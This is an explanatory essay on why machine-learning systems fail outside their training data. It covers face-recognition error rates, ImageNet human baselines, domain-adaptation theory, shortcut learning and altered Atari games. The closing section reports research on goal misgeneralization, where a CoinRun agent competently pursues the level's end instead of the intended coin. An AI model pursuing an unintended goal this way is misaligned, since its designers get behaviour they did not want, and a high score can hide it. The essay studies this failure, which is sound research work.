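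Search is harder than verification because each search gives the system many chances to be wrong. If a system simply compared a photograph with 12 million others at a false match rate of one in a million, it would return an average of 12 strangers per search. Search systems therefore need a stricter threshold or a person to review the candidates.

Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within what he calls the "capture envelope". The envelope covers things like lighting, blur and the angle of the head, which can nominally be up to 5 degrees to either side. Many photographs well outside the envelope still work, as the demonstration showed, but they can't be relied on. Much of the remaining error comes from very poor images,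 long-term ageing, injuries and children's faces, and identical twins are a problem even in perfect photographs.

Some inputs outside a system's normal range make it accept the wrong person rather than miss the right one. Grother gives the example of a 32-by-24-pixel picture that got a high similarity score against a photograph of somebody else. He advises keeping such anomalous inputs away from deep networks. A person would probably say that such a picture was too poor to judge, but a network still gives it a score.

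Accuracy also depends on whose faces the system compares. Grother reports results for one algorithm whose threshold was set to give an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. When it compared two different men aged 20 to 35, both born in Poland, the rate was about one in 24,000. For men of the same age born in Ghana, it was about one in 1,550, roughly 15 times higher. According to NIST slides from December 2025, a system normally can't correct for this by adjusting its threshold to the person in the photograph.

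According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches come mainly from similarity between faces and happen even with excellent photographs. NIST adds that a group's false match rate can be higher because the training data contained too few of its members. In that case, the problem is a distribution shift that a single overall accuracy figure would hide. The photographs may be as clear as any in the training data, but the network has had less training in telling members of that group apart.

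### One person's score on ImageNet

The best-known human baseline for recognising objects is an error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. In ImageNet's annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked correct if one of them matched the official label.

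The 5.1% error rate comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author. Karpathy practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second person, who had practised on only 100, labelled 258 images and got 12.0% wrong. The paper concluded that people need a lot of training to be competitive at this task. Most people can see that a photograph shows a dog, but few can name the breed, so much of the difference between the two scores may come from knowledge of the 1,000 classes rather than eyesight.

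Karpathy competed against GoogLeNet, which had won the 2014 contest. Of the 1,500 images, GoogLeNet alone got 72 wrong, Karpathy alone got 46 wrong, and both got 30 wrong, so GoogLeNet's error rate was 6.8%. A judge who could always tell which one was right would have missed only 2% of the images. As with the examiners and the face networks, the person and the network often failed on different images.

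In 2015, networks' error rates fell below the human figure of 5.1%. Researchers at Microsoft first reached 4.94%, then 3.57% by the end of the year. The first result is too close to the human score to show that the network was better, because the human score was measured on 1,500 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The second clearly beats one well-prepared person on this contest's labels, but that is not enough to conclude that networks had become better than people at recognising objects.

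ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, but a picture of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study of a sample of ImageNet images in which 40% to 60% had more than one correct label. When a test accepts only one of them, a network may score highly partly because it has learned which object the dataset's creators tended to choose.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a more careful comparison. They accepted every correct label for an image and spent far longer preparing five people, who then labelled images from all 1,000 classes. A panel of experts reviewed the answers of both people and networks on 1,000 images. Only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five, and people were still more accurate on the classes that were objects rather than animals. By this standard,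 networks reached the level of a well-trained person about five years later than the original baseline suggested.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a related problem in comparisons between networks. They collected more reliable labels for ImageNet's validation images and rescored recent networks with them. The networks' gains over earlier ones were substantially smaller than on the original labels, evidently because some of the apparent progress had come from fitting the quirks of the old labelling procedure.

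Wrong labels can also make networks look worse than they are, especially on test sets built from images that networks get wrong. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky", a network that correctly answers "wolf" will be marked wrong, and a search for difficult images will pick up the photograph. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. The estimate depends partly on one volunteer's judgement, but even half that rate would make a network's score on the collection a poor guide to how often it fails on images a person would get right.

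## What theory says about performance outside the training data

DeepFace was less accurate on YouTube clips than on celebrity photographs, and its score on the photographs was not enough to predict the size of the drop. Theory gives a firm guarantee about performance on new inputs from the same source as the test cases, but a much weaker one about inputs from other sources. It also helps explain why training often produces a rule that works only on inputs like the training data.

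### What a test score guarantees

Suppose developers freeze a network's weights and test it on m cases, drawing each one independently from the same source. A case counts as 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The measured error is the average of these numbers, and the true error is the average over everything the source could produce. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

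probability of a gap of ε or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, a small chance of being misled, and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

Labeled Faces in the Wild has 6,000 pairs, so with m = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most √(3.69/12,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. This bound is cautious because it covers every possible error rate. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the same guarantee applies to networks with any number of weights.

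The developers must choose the network before they see the test results. If they try 100 networks on the same 6,000 cases and keep the best, they have had 100 chances to be misled, and the allowance grows to 2.6 points. Training is a far larger search of the same kind, since it chooses among all possible settings of the weights. For a class of H possible rules and N training examples, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an allowance proportional to √(log H / N). A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Even with a million training examples, the allowance is more than 300 percentage points, so under this bound a low training error guarantees nothing. Later theoretical work gives tighter bounds for particular networks, but a held-out test avoids the problem.

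Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the measured error and its expected value, which is the error rate on the source of the test cases. The guarantee therefore extends to later use only if later inputs come from the same source. For example, a network that is right about every daytime photograph and wrong about every night-time one scores 99% on a test in which 1% of the photographs show night scenes. A customer who uses it only at night will get 0% accuracy, even though the inequality still holds for the original source.

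*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) extends the classical guarantees to mild shifts, in which no kind of input becomes much more common. If no kind is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the error rate can be at most ten times as high. In the example, night scenes become 100 times as common, which is enough to turn a 1% error rate into 100%. Aaronson and his co-authors add that this result does not cover most cases people care about, because a new source may contain inputs that never occurred in the old one.

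Testing the network again on data from the new source restores the full guarantee, but someone has to supply the correct answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a bound for language models on a new distribution of prompts, assuming a program can grade their answers to those prompts.

### A bound for a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be guaranteed when the new source comes without labels. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling, their answer is:

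error on new source ≤ error on old source + ½ × distance + λ

The distance depends on how often rules in the class disagree with each other on each source. A pair of rules disagrees on some share of the old source's inputs and some share of the new source's, and half the distance is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single rule in the class can achieve.

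The proof takes three steps. Call the trained rule h and the best joint rule h*.

1. On the new source, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most the rate on the old source plus half the distance, because half the distance is the largest possible change.
3. On the old source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there.

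Adding these up leaves the old error of h, half the distance, and the errors of h* on both sources, which together are λ.

For example, a set of photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels, and in the training photographs 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A grass rule, which labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel, is right 95% of the time. A shape rule, based on the animal's shape, is right 90% of the time on any background. If new photographs have random backgrounds, the grass rule is right 50% of the time. If they have swapped backgrounds, with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it is right 5% of the time.

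Suppose these are the only two rules in the class, and the shape rule's mistakes are independent of the background. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 86% of the swapped ones. The difference, 72 points, is half the distance. The shape rule has the lowest total error, 10% on each set of photographs, so λ is 20%. For the grass rule on swapped backgrounds, the bound is 5% + 72% + 20% = 97%, and the actual error is 95%.

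| New photographs | Grass rule, actual error | Grass rule, bound | Shape rule, actual error | Shape rule, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 5% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 61% | 10% | 66% |
| Swapped backgrounds | 95% | 97% | 10% | 102% |

When backgrounds are swapped, the bound is nearly exact for the grass rule but useless for the shape rule, which loses no accuracy. The distance and λ are the same for both rules because they depend on the whole class of rules, not on the one that training picked.

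Training directly lowers only the error on the old source. The distance tends to be large for a deep network, because the network can represent an enormous number of rules and a single pair of rules is enough to make it large. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell which source an unlabelled input came from. The better the classifier does, the greater the distance. They tested this on Amazon reviews, using simple linear rules based on 1,600 common words and word pairs to tell praise from complaint. When rules trained on reviews of books or DVDs were used on reviews of clothing, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The estimate was still informative, because the rules made more errors on more distant kinds of product.

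Measuring λ requires labels from the new source, and anyone with enough of those labels would have little need for the bound. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for product reviews, because most words that praise one product also praise others. But "unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller and criticism in a review of a toaster. If many words varied like this, no single rule would do well on both products, and λ would be large.

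### Rules the data cannot tell apart

The bounds so far take the learned rule as given. Training picks a fragile rule partly because, as a matter of logic, examples alone never determine what to do with an input that is not among them.

In his no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, David Wolpert proved that every learning method has the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training data if all ways of labelling the inputs are equally likely. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three binary digits, and training reveals the labels of six. The other two can have labels 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever a learner guesses, it will get both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%.

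The no free lunch theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely. In practice they are not, which limits what the theorem can show about real networks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, that the built-in preferences of neural networks, called inductive biases, suit this structure, and that a general preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that have simple explanations. The theorem is therefore compatible with networks succeeding on new inputs, but it shows that their success depends on inductive biases that did not come from the data.

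*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a bias that led a network to learn the wrong rule. The network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two groups: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the objects moved. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network would have avoided this mistake because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not have used position in this way.

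Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing on held-out data from the same source can never reveal this kind of shortcut, because the cue still predicts the right answer in that data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a more general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is the early course of an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both fit the early figures equally well, but about 30% of the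 population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. More precise early figures would not help much in choosing between them.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the usual test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

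The fall in average performance and the growth in the spread are separate findings. If the training data had made every copy learn the same bad rule, all of them would have failed to about the same extent. The spread means that the arbitrary choice of seed affected how well each copy performed. Its effect was small compared with the fall in the average, since even the best copies did badly.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied simplified networks with random, untrained first layers. They proved that for any such network, a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same test score. The weakness depends on the random choices made in building that network, and an ordinary test of either network would not reveal it.

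### When the wrong rule scores better

In the cows and camels example, unlike the stars and moons one, the training photographs distinguish between the two rules. The grass rule classifies 95% of them correctly, and the shape rule 90%. Gradient descent lowers the loss on those photographs, so it is likely to produce a network that relies on grass.

Using both cues does not help. The best way to combine two independent cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(95/5) = 2.94 for the background and ln(90/10) = 2.20 for the shape. Whenever they disagree, the background decides the answer. Even with unlimited data, an ideal learner would therefore give the same answers as the grass rule, and 95% of them would be wrong once the backgrounds are swapped. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because it comes from a mismatch between the training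 data and the task.

If shape were right 99% of the time, the ideal learner would follow shape. Real networks may not, because standard training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the strength of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. When they shuffled the digits among the pictures after training, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the photographs instead made no difference, so the networks were relying only on the digits.

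Shah and colleagues found the same preference for simple cues even when it reduced accuracy. In one artificial dataset, a single straight boundary was right 95% of the time, while more complicated boundaries could be right every time. The networks still relied on the simple cue. Training several networks and averaging them did not fix the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data. Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to separate simple cues from complex ones, and they only conjecture that networks behave the same way on natural photographs.

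How visible a cue is matters as well as how simple it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a core cue that is always right and a spurious cue that is right a share α of the time. The model favours the spurious cue when

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where strength is the size of the cue's signal in the input. With α = 0.95, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so a background signal only about 11% stronger than the animal's shape would be enough. Grass often fills more of a photograph than the cow does.

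LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can keep a network from learning the true rule. Their inputs are long strings of values, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value is useful alone. The third value is the shortcut, and it equals the right answer in nearly every example. They trained a two-layer network on enough examples that it would have learned the true rule without the shortcut. As the strings get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut holds and 0% on inputs where it fails.

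The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Once the network gets most examples right by a wide margin, their loss is close to zero and their gradients are tiny, so little pushes the weights towards the true rule. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the strings grow longer. When exceptions remain a constant share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. This result is more hopeful for real datasets, which usually contain at least a few exceptions, such as pictures of cows on beaches.

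The training method can also affect how well a network performs outside its training data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different cues at a more even pace. The task was to recognise digits in pictures that also contained a misleading pixel. Ordinary gradient descent favours the most prominent cue, which is harmful only when that cue is the wrong one. It therefore did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant cue, and worse when the pixel was bright.

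### Beyond the edge of the data

Shortcuts explain failures on inputs that contain familiar cues in unfamiliar combinations. An input can also lie outside the range of the training data, like the tile of side 10 for a function trained on a tile of side 2. How a network's units work largely determines what it does on such inputs.

Most modern networks use ReLUs, units that turn negative sums into zero. Far enough out in any one direction, each unit's sum stays positive or stays negative, so the network's output follows a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for two-layer networks and finds that the output often becomes straight very close to the edge of the training data. These networks therefore miss most curved functions outside the training range, but they can extrapolate a linear function if the training data are suitable.

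More data from the same range does not fix a ReLU network's errors outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that learned x² from examples between −3 and 3. Additional examples cut the error inside that range almost tenfold by improving the placement of the bends in the network's output, but the number of bends hardly changed, and the output still continued in a straight line beyond the last bend. Even a network that matched the curve's value of 9 and slope of 6 at x = 3, then continued in a straight line, would give 9 + 7 × 6 = 51 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100.

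Other kinds of unit fail differently, but none can remove the ambiguity about how a function continues beyond the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine wave with a degree-nine polynomial that closely matches it between −π and π. At π the two differ by only 0.007, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. Examples from the first range can't show whether the data come from a wave or a polynomial, and for any such range, infinitely many functions agree inside it and differ outside. Any guarantee about performance outside the range therefore has to assume something about what happens there, for instance that the pattern repeats.

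Scientists who use networks to model physical systems often run into this, since they may want predictions for conditions nobody has measured. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) cites several studies in which networks extrapolated poorly even though their loss included the system's governing equations. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests combining networks with explicit formulas, which would supply some of the missing assumptions.

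For photographs, extrapolation may be less extreme than a line running off to infinity. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training data in various ways, including corrupted photographs and drawings of familiar objects. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. If 70% of the training photographs showed cows, that guess would be "cow, with probability 0.7".

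This does not contradict the results about straight lines. A blurred photograph is unfamiliar, but its pixel values are no larger than usual, so it is not far from the training data in the sense used in those proofs. A drift towards caution would also be useful, because a system could hand over to a person when its outputs approach the constant, and Kang and colleagues show how to use it for decisions of this kind. But it is only a tendency, and Grother's tiny picture, which received a high score for the wrong person, is an exception.

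### Why transfer often works anyway

These bounds are all upper limits, so large failures on a new source are possible under them but not certain. In the cow example, the shape rule makes no more mistakes than before, even though its bound rises to 102%. Aaronson and his co-authors think the condition in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is almost never met in the cases that matter in practice, including many where networks do well.

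They illustrate this with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. In the new pictures, that pixel is yellow. A rule that is right when the pixel is red and wrong when it is yellow fits the training data perfectly, and the distance between the two sources of pictures can be as large as possible. Yet nobody seriously expects a real network to mistake cats for dogs because one pixel changed.

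Aaronson and colleagues explain the difference by sparsity, meaning that a rule uses few of the available features. If the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k features out of n, the number of training examples needed grows roughly with k × log n, which is manageable even if n is huge. Low error then carries over to any new source where the features used by either rule have the same distribution as before, even if everything else changes. This result covers the shape rule, because the animals' shapes are the same on sand as on grass, but not the grass rule, because the feature it uses has changed.

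Matching on only the features of the true rule is not enough, as the rule with the red pixel shows. The theorem explains well why transfer is possible, but applying it to a trained network requires finding out which features the network uses. The test score can't show whether the network uses a feature that never varied in training.

Linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks, illustrate the effect. Aaronson and colleagues trained them on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. A model that used about 102 of the 711 columns of data scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. One that used about 702 columns scored 87.6% and 77.3%. Testing only on Californians would not have revealed the gap of more than nine points between the two models in Texas. The models that used more columns also used ones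 whose values differed more between the two states. This fits the theory, but the researchers present it as an association, not a test of the theorem.

Another approach is to widen the training data so that the new source differs less from it. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of their bound for several training sources, which uses the distance between the new source and a mixture of the old ones. This mixture can be much closer to the new source than any of the old sources is on its own.

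In the cow example, adding a small share of photographs from the swapped source is enough to make shape the better rule on the training data. If that share is q, the grass rule is right 0.95 − 0.9q of the time, which falls below the shape rule's 90% once q exceeds about 5.6%. With a tenth of the photographs swapped, the grass rule scores 86%. Simplicity bias could still keep a network using the grass rule for a while, even though the shape rule would now give a lower training loss.

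What matters here is the variety of the data, and simply collecting more from the same source can have mixed effects. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total length is

bits to describe the rule + N × bits to correct its mistakes on an average example

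A more accurate but more complicated rule gives a shorter total description than a simple one only when N is large enough that the bits it saves on corrections exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and, at 95% accuracy, 0.29 bits per photograph to correct. An improved shape rule with 99% accuracy takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.08 bits per photograph to correct, so it gives the shorter total after about 9,000 photographs. A third rule might also identify individual farms by their fences and store which animals each one keeps. If it takes 50,000 bits to describe and 0.02 bits per photograph to correct, it gives a shorter total than the shape rule after about 800,000 photographs, but it will be less reliable than the shape rule on farms that weren't in the training data.

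Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, with colour as the simple shortcut and small watermarks as the complicated one. Networks switched cues at close to the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976 between prediction and result. However, they switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. The cues in the experiment were also cleanly separate, which is rare in natural photographs. The theory may also explain why earlier training on varied data should help. A network that has already learned something about shapes needs fewer additional bits to describe the shape rule, so it can adopt that rule after fewer examples.

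D'Amour and colleagues tested a network trained first on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, and then on ImageNet. On photographs with severely altered contrast, it averaged 46.2% accuracy, compared with 9.1% for ResNet-50. It was also a larger network, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the data alone. Across thirty copies that differed only in their ImageNet training, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but 1.9 points on those with altered contrast. Even after training on 300 million images, chance still partly determined which of many networks, equally good on ordinary photographs, the training produced.

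## Tests that change the game or the opponent

Researchers have two ways to test how much of a program's skill at Breakout or Go survives a change. They can alter the game, for instance by recolouring the paddle, and see whether the score falls. Or they can keep the rules and train a second program to beat the first. Training an opponent can reveal weaknesses that nobody had imagined, because researchers don't have to think of the change in advance.

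### From harder games to easier ones

Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, a deep reinforcement-learning method, only on standard Breakout and then tested it on several new versions. These versions moved the paddle, put a wall in the middle of the screen, gave the player a randomly placed target, or added a juggling task. The researchers' own program, which learned rules of cause and effect for the objects on the screen, beat A3C on every version. A3C adapted poorly to the wall and the random target.

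The comparison favored A3C in one way, because its scores came from the best two of five training runs while the other program's came from all five. But A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth as many as DQN, so its failures are weak evidence about networks that have mastered the game.

Many Atari games also came with optional modes and difficulty levels. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these to test DQN and found that its skill carried over poorly from one setting to another. The games' designers made the settings for human players, so researchers could not invent changes to suit their own argument.

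Blüml and colleagues object that changes of this kind often make a game harder. People also score lower in a harder game, so a program's lower score is not necessarily a sign of brittleness. They therefore tested programs on games they had made easier.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes numbers in the console's working memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' speed. Some games store the same fact twice, which makes the editing harder. Pong keeps the height of the opposing paddle in cells 21 and 50, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it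 a moment later.

The first version of this toolkit, also called HackAtari, had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of 33 games.

Pong is the clearest example of what such edits can reveal. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer controls one of the paddles and moves it toward the height of the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Networks trained on Pong came to rely on the height of that paddle, which is a shortcut like the grass behind the cows.

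An edit called Lazy Enemy revealed that the network was using the opposing paddle to locate the ball. The edit holds that paddle still whenever the ball travels towards the network's side. The ball flies as before and the opponent is, if anything, weaker, but the paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Importance maps, which are meant to show which parts of the screen influence a network, had not revealed this shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which was consistent with the network following the ball.

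A network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, normally beat the computer by about 18 points. It lost by about 15 against the lazy opponent. A random player loses by about 21, the largest possible margin, so the network had kept little of its skill.

### People and programs on the same changes

To check that their changes were easy for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for another 15. The results are probably based on 128 players, because the appendix reports that 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The paper also gives the number as 134 in one place.

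The programs were trained with six reinforcement-learning methods, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Each program had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and none of the altered one. The table gives typical scores before and after six of the changes.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
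| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, player recoloured | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In nearly every row, PPO scores far above these beginners on the original game but level with them or below them on the changed one. Freeway may be the strangest case. When the traffic is stopped, crossing the road is trivial, and people doubled their score, but DQN's score fell from 27 to 0.

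To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract what random play would earn in the same version, and then calculate

change = (altered score − original score) / original score

In Breakout, PPO's score above random play fell 99%, from 389.7 to 3, while human players' score rose 32%, from 7.04 to 9.31.

By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on Bank Heist and Ms Pac-Man. The change to Bank Heist replaced two of the banks with police cars that constantly chase the player. In Ms Pac-Man, players may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that did not exist in the new maze. Learning such a route would mean that people were overfitting too, though they lost much less of their score than the programs did.

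IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other methods did worse. But IMPALA's average across a larger set of about 30 changes to 17 games stayed above that of the professional tester used in earlier Atari studies. This average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few enormous scores cannot explain it. IMPALA was therefore brittle but still superhuman, because its scores on the original games were so high. Blüml and colleagues suggest that how it collects data and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test either explanation.

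The effect also depended on the kind of change. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than usual. The colour of the paddle and ball did matter, perhaps because a network has to find them in every frame to play. PPO receives the screen in greyscale, so a new colour reaches it only as a change in brightness.

### Programs that receive a list of objects

One possible remedy is to give the program the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size, instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues also tested programs of this kind and, as expected, recolouring had very little effect on them. The best program, which chose its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games.

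However, most changes to how a game played still caused large drops in performance. A list of objects removes shortcuts based on colour but can leave others. In Pong, the list would normally include the opposing paddle's position, and earlier work had found that programs using such lists learned to follow that paddle too.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The gap between people and programs is large, but several features of the study exaggerate it. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most programs did badly on them, so "10 of 15" does not estimate how often IMPALA would fail after a random change. The human players all played the altered game last, after an extra 15 minutes of practice. They could also keep learning as they played it, while the programs' weights were frozen. A sample instruction page also stated what had changed ("All cars are stopped").

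Scores can also rise for reasons other than skill. In Asterix, the change made the objects worth more points, and the score from random play rose from about 219 to 2,063.

These problems matter much less for the programs' drops in performance. Extra practice by the people cannot explain why PPO fell from 391 to 4 in Breakout. But people bring a lifetime of experience to a game. They know that a stopped car is safer than a moving one, while a network trained only on Freeway has never encountered a stopped car. The study measures how well people and programs cope with a change given everything they have already learned, and people have learned far more about the world.

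Most of the methods also date from 2015 to 2020, and Agent57 was not among them. The title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, is broader than the evidence, though a footnote limits "intelligence" to adapting to simplified tasks.

Other groups have since used this kind of test. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates programs on 25 combinations of paddle and brick colours in Breakout, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses altered versions of Atari games to test programs trained on 13 originals. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games from scratch so researchers can edit the rules as well as the memory. Blüml and colleagues warn that as such benchmarks become popular, developers may tune their programs to the particular changes they contain.

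### Training on the altered game

A network might fail on an altered game because it cannot learn that game, or because its training did not prepare it for the change. To distinguish these explanations, Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO networks directly on the altered versions, for 10 million frames each.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered |
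|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the games, the new networks played the altered version at least about as well as the old ones had played the original. The same method can evidently learn to win at Pong without relying on the opposing paddle. In these games, the old networks failed because of what they had trained on, not because of a limit on what they could learn. Each new network trained only on the altered version, so the experiment does not show whether one network would learn a single rule that works in both.

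Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are exceptions and probably have a different explanation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but takes away those points, so a program that learns from points alone has to stumble on a distant reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. PPO never found it. People could read in the instructions that the aim was to rescue the joey, so the change made the game easier for them.

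### Learning the wrong goal

The Kangaroo result raises the question of what a game-playing network has learned to pursue. CoinRun, a simple game in the style of Sonic, allows a cleaner test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it to measure how well programs handle new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and monsters, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. A generator can produce as many different levels as a researcher wants.

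Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The program still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward in training, so the program could not learn from the rewards which of them was the aim.

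Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary loss of skill, in which the character dies or gets stuck and the program achieves nothing in particular. A program that has learned the wrong goal still competently pursues something its designers did not want, so "collapse" does not describe its behaviour very well.

The problem can be hard to see from the score alone. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline program collected it 55.50% of the time because the coin often lay in its path. The trained program's small advantage may have come only from being better at staying alive. When it missed the coin, it kept running to the right.

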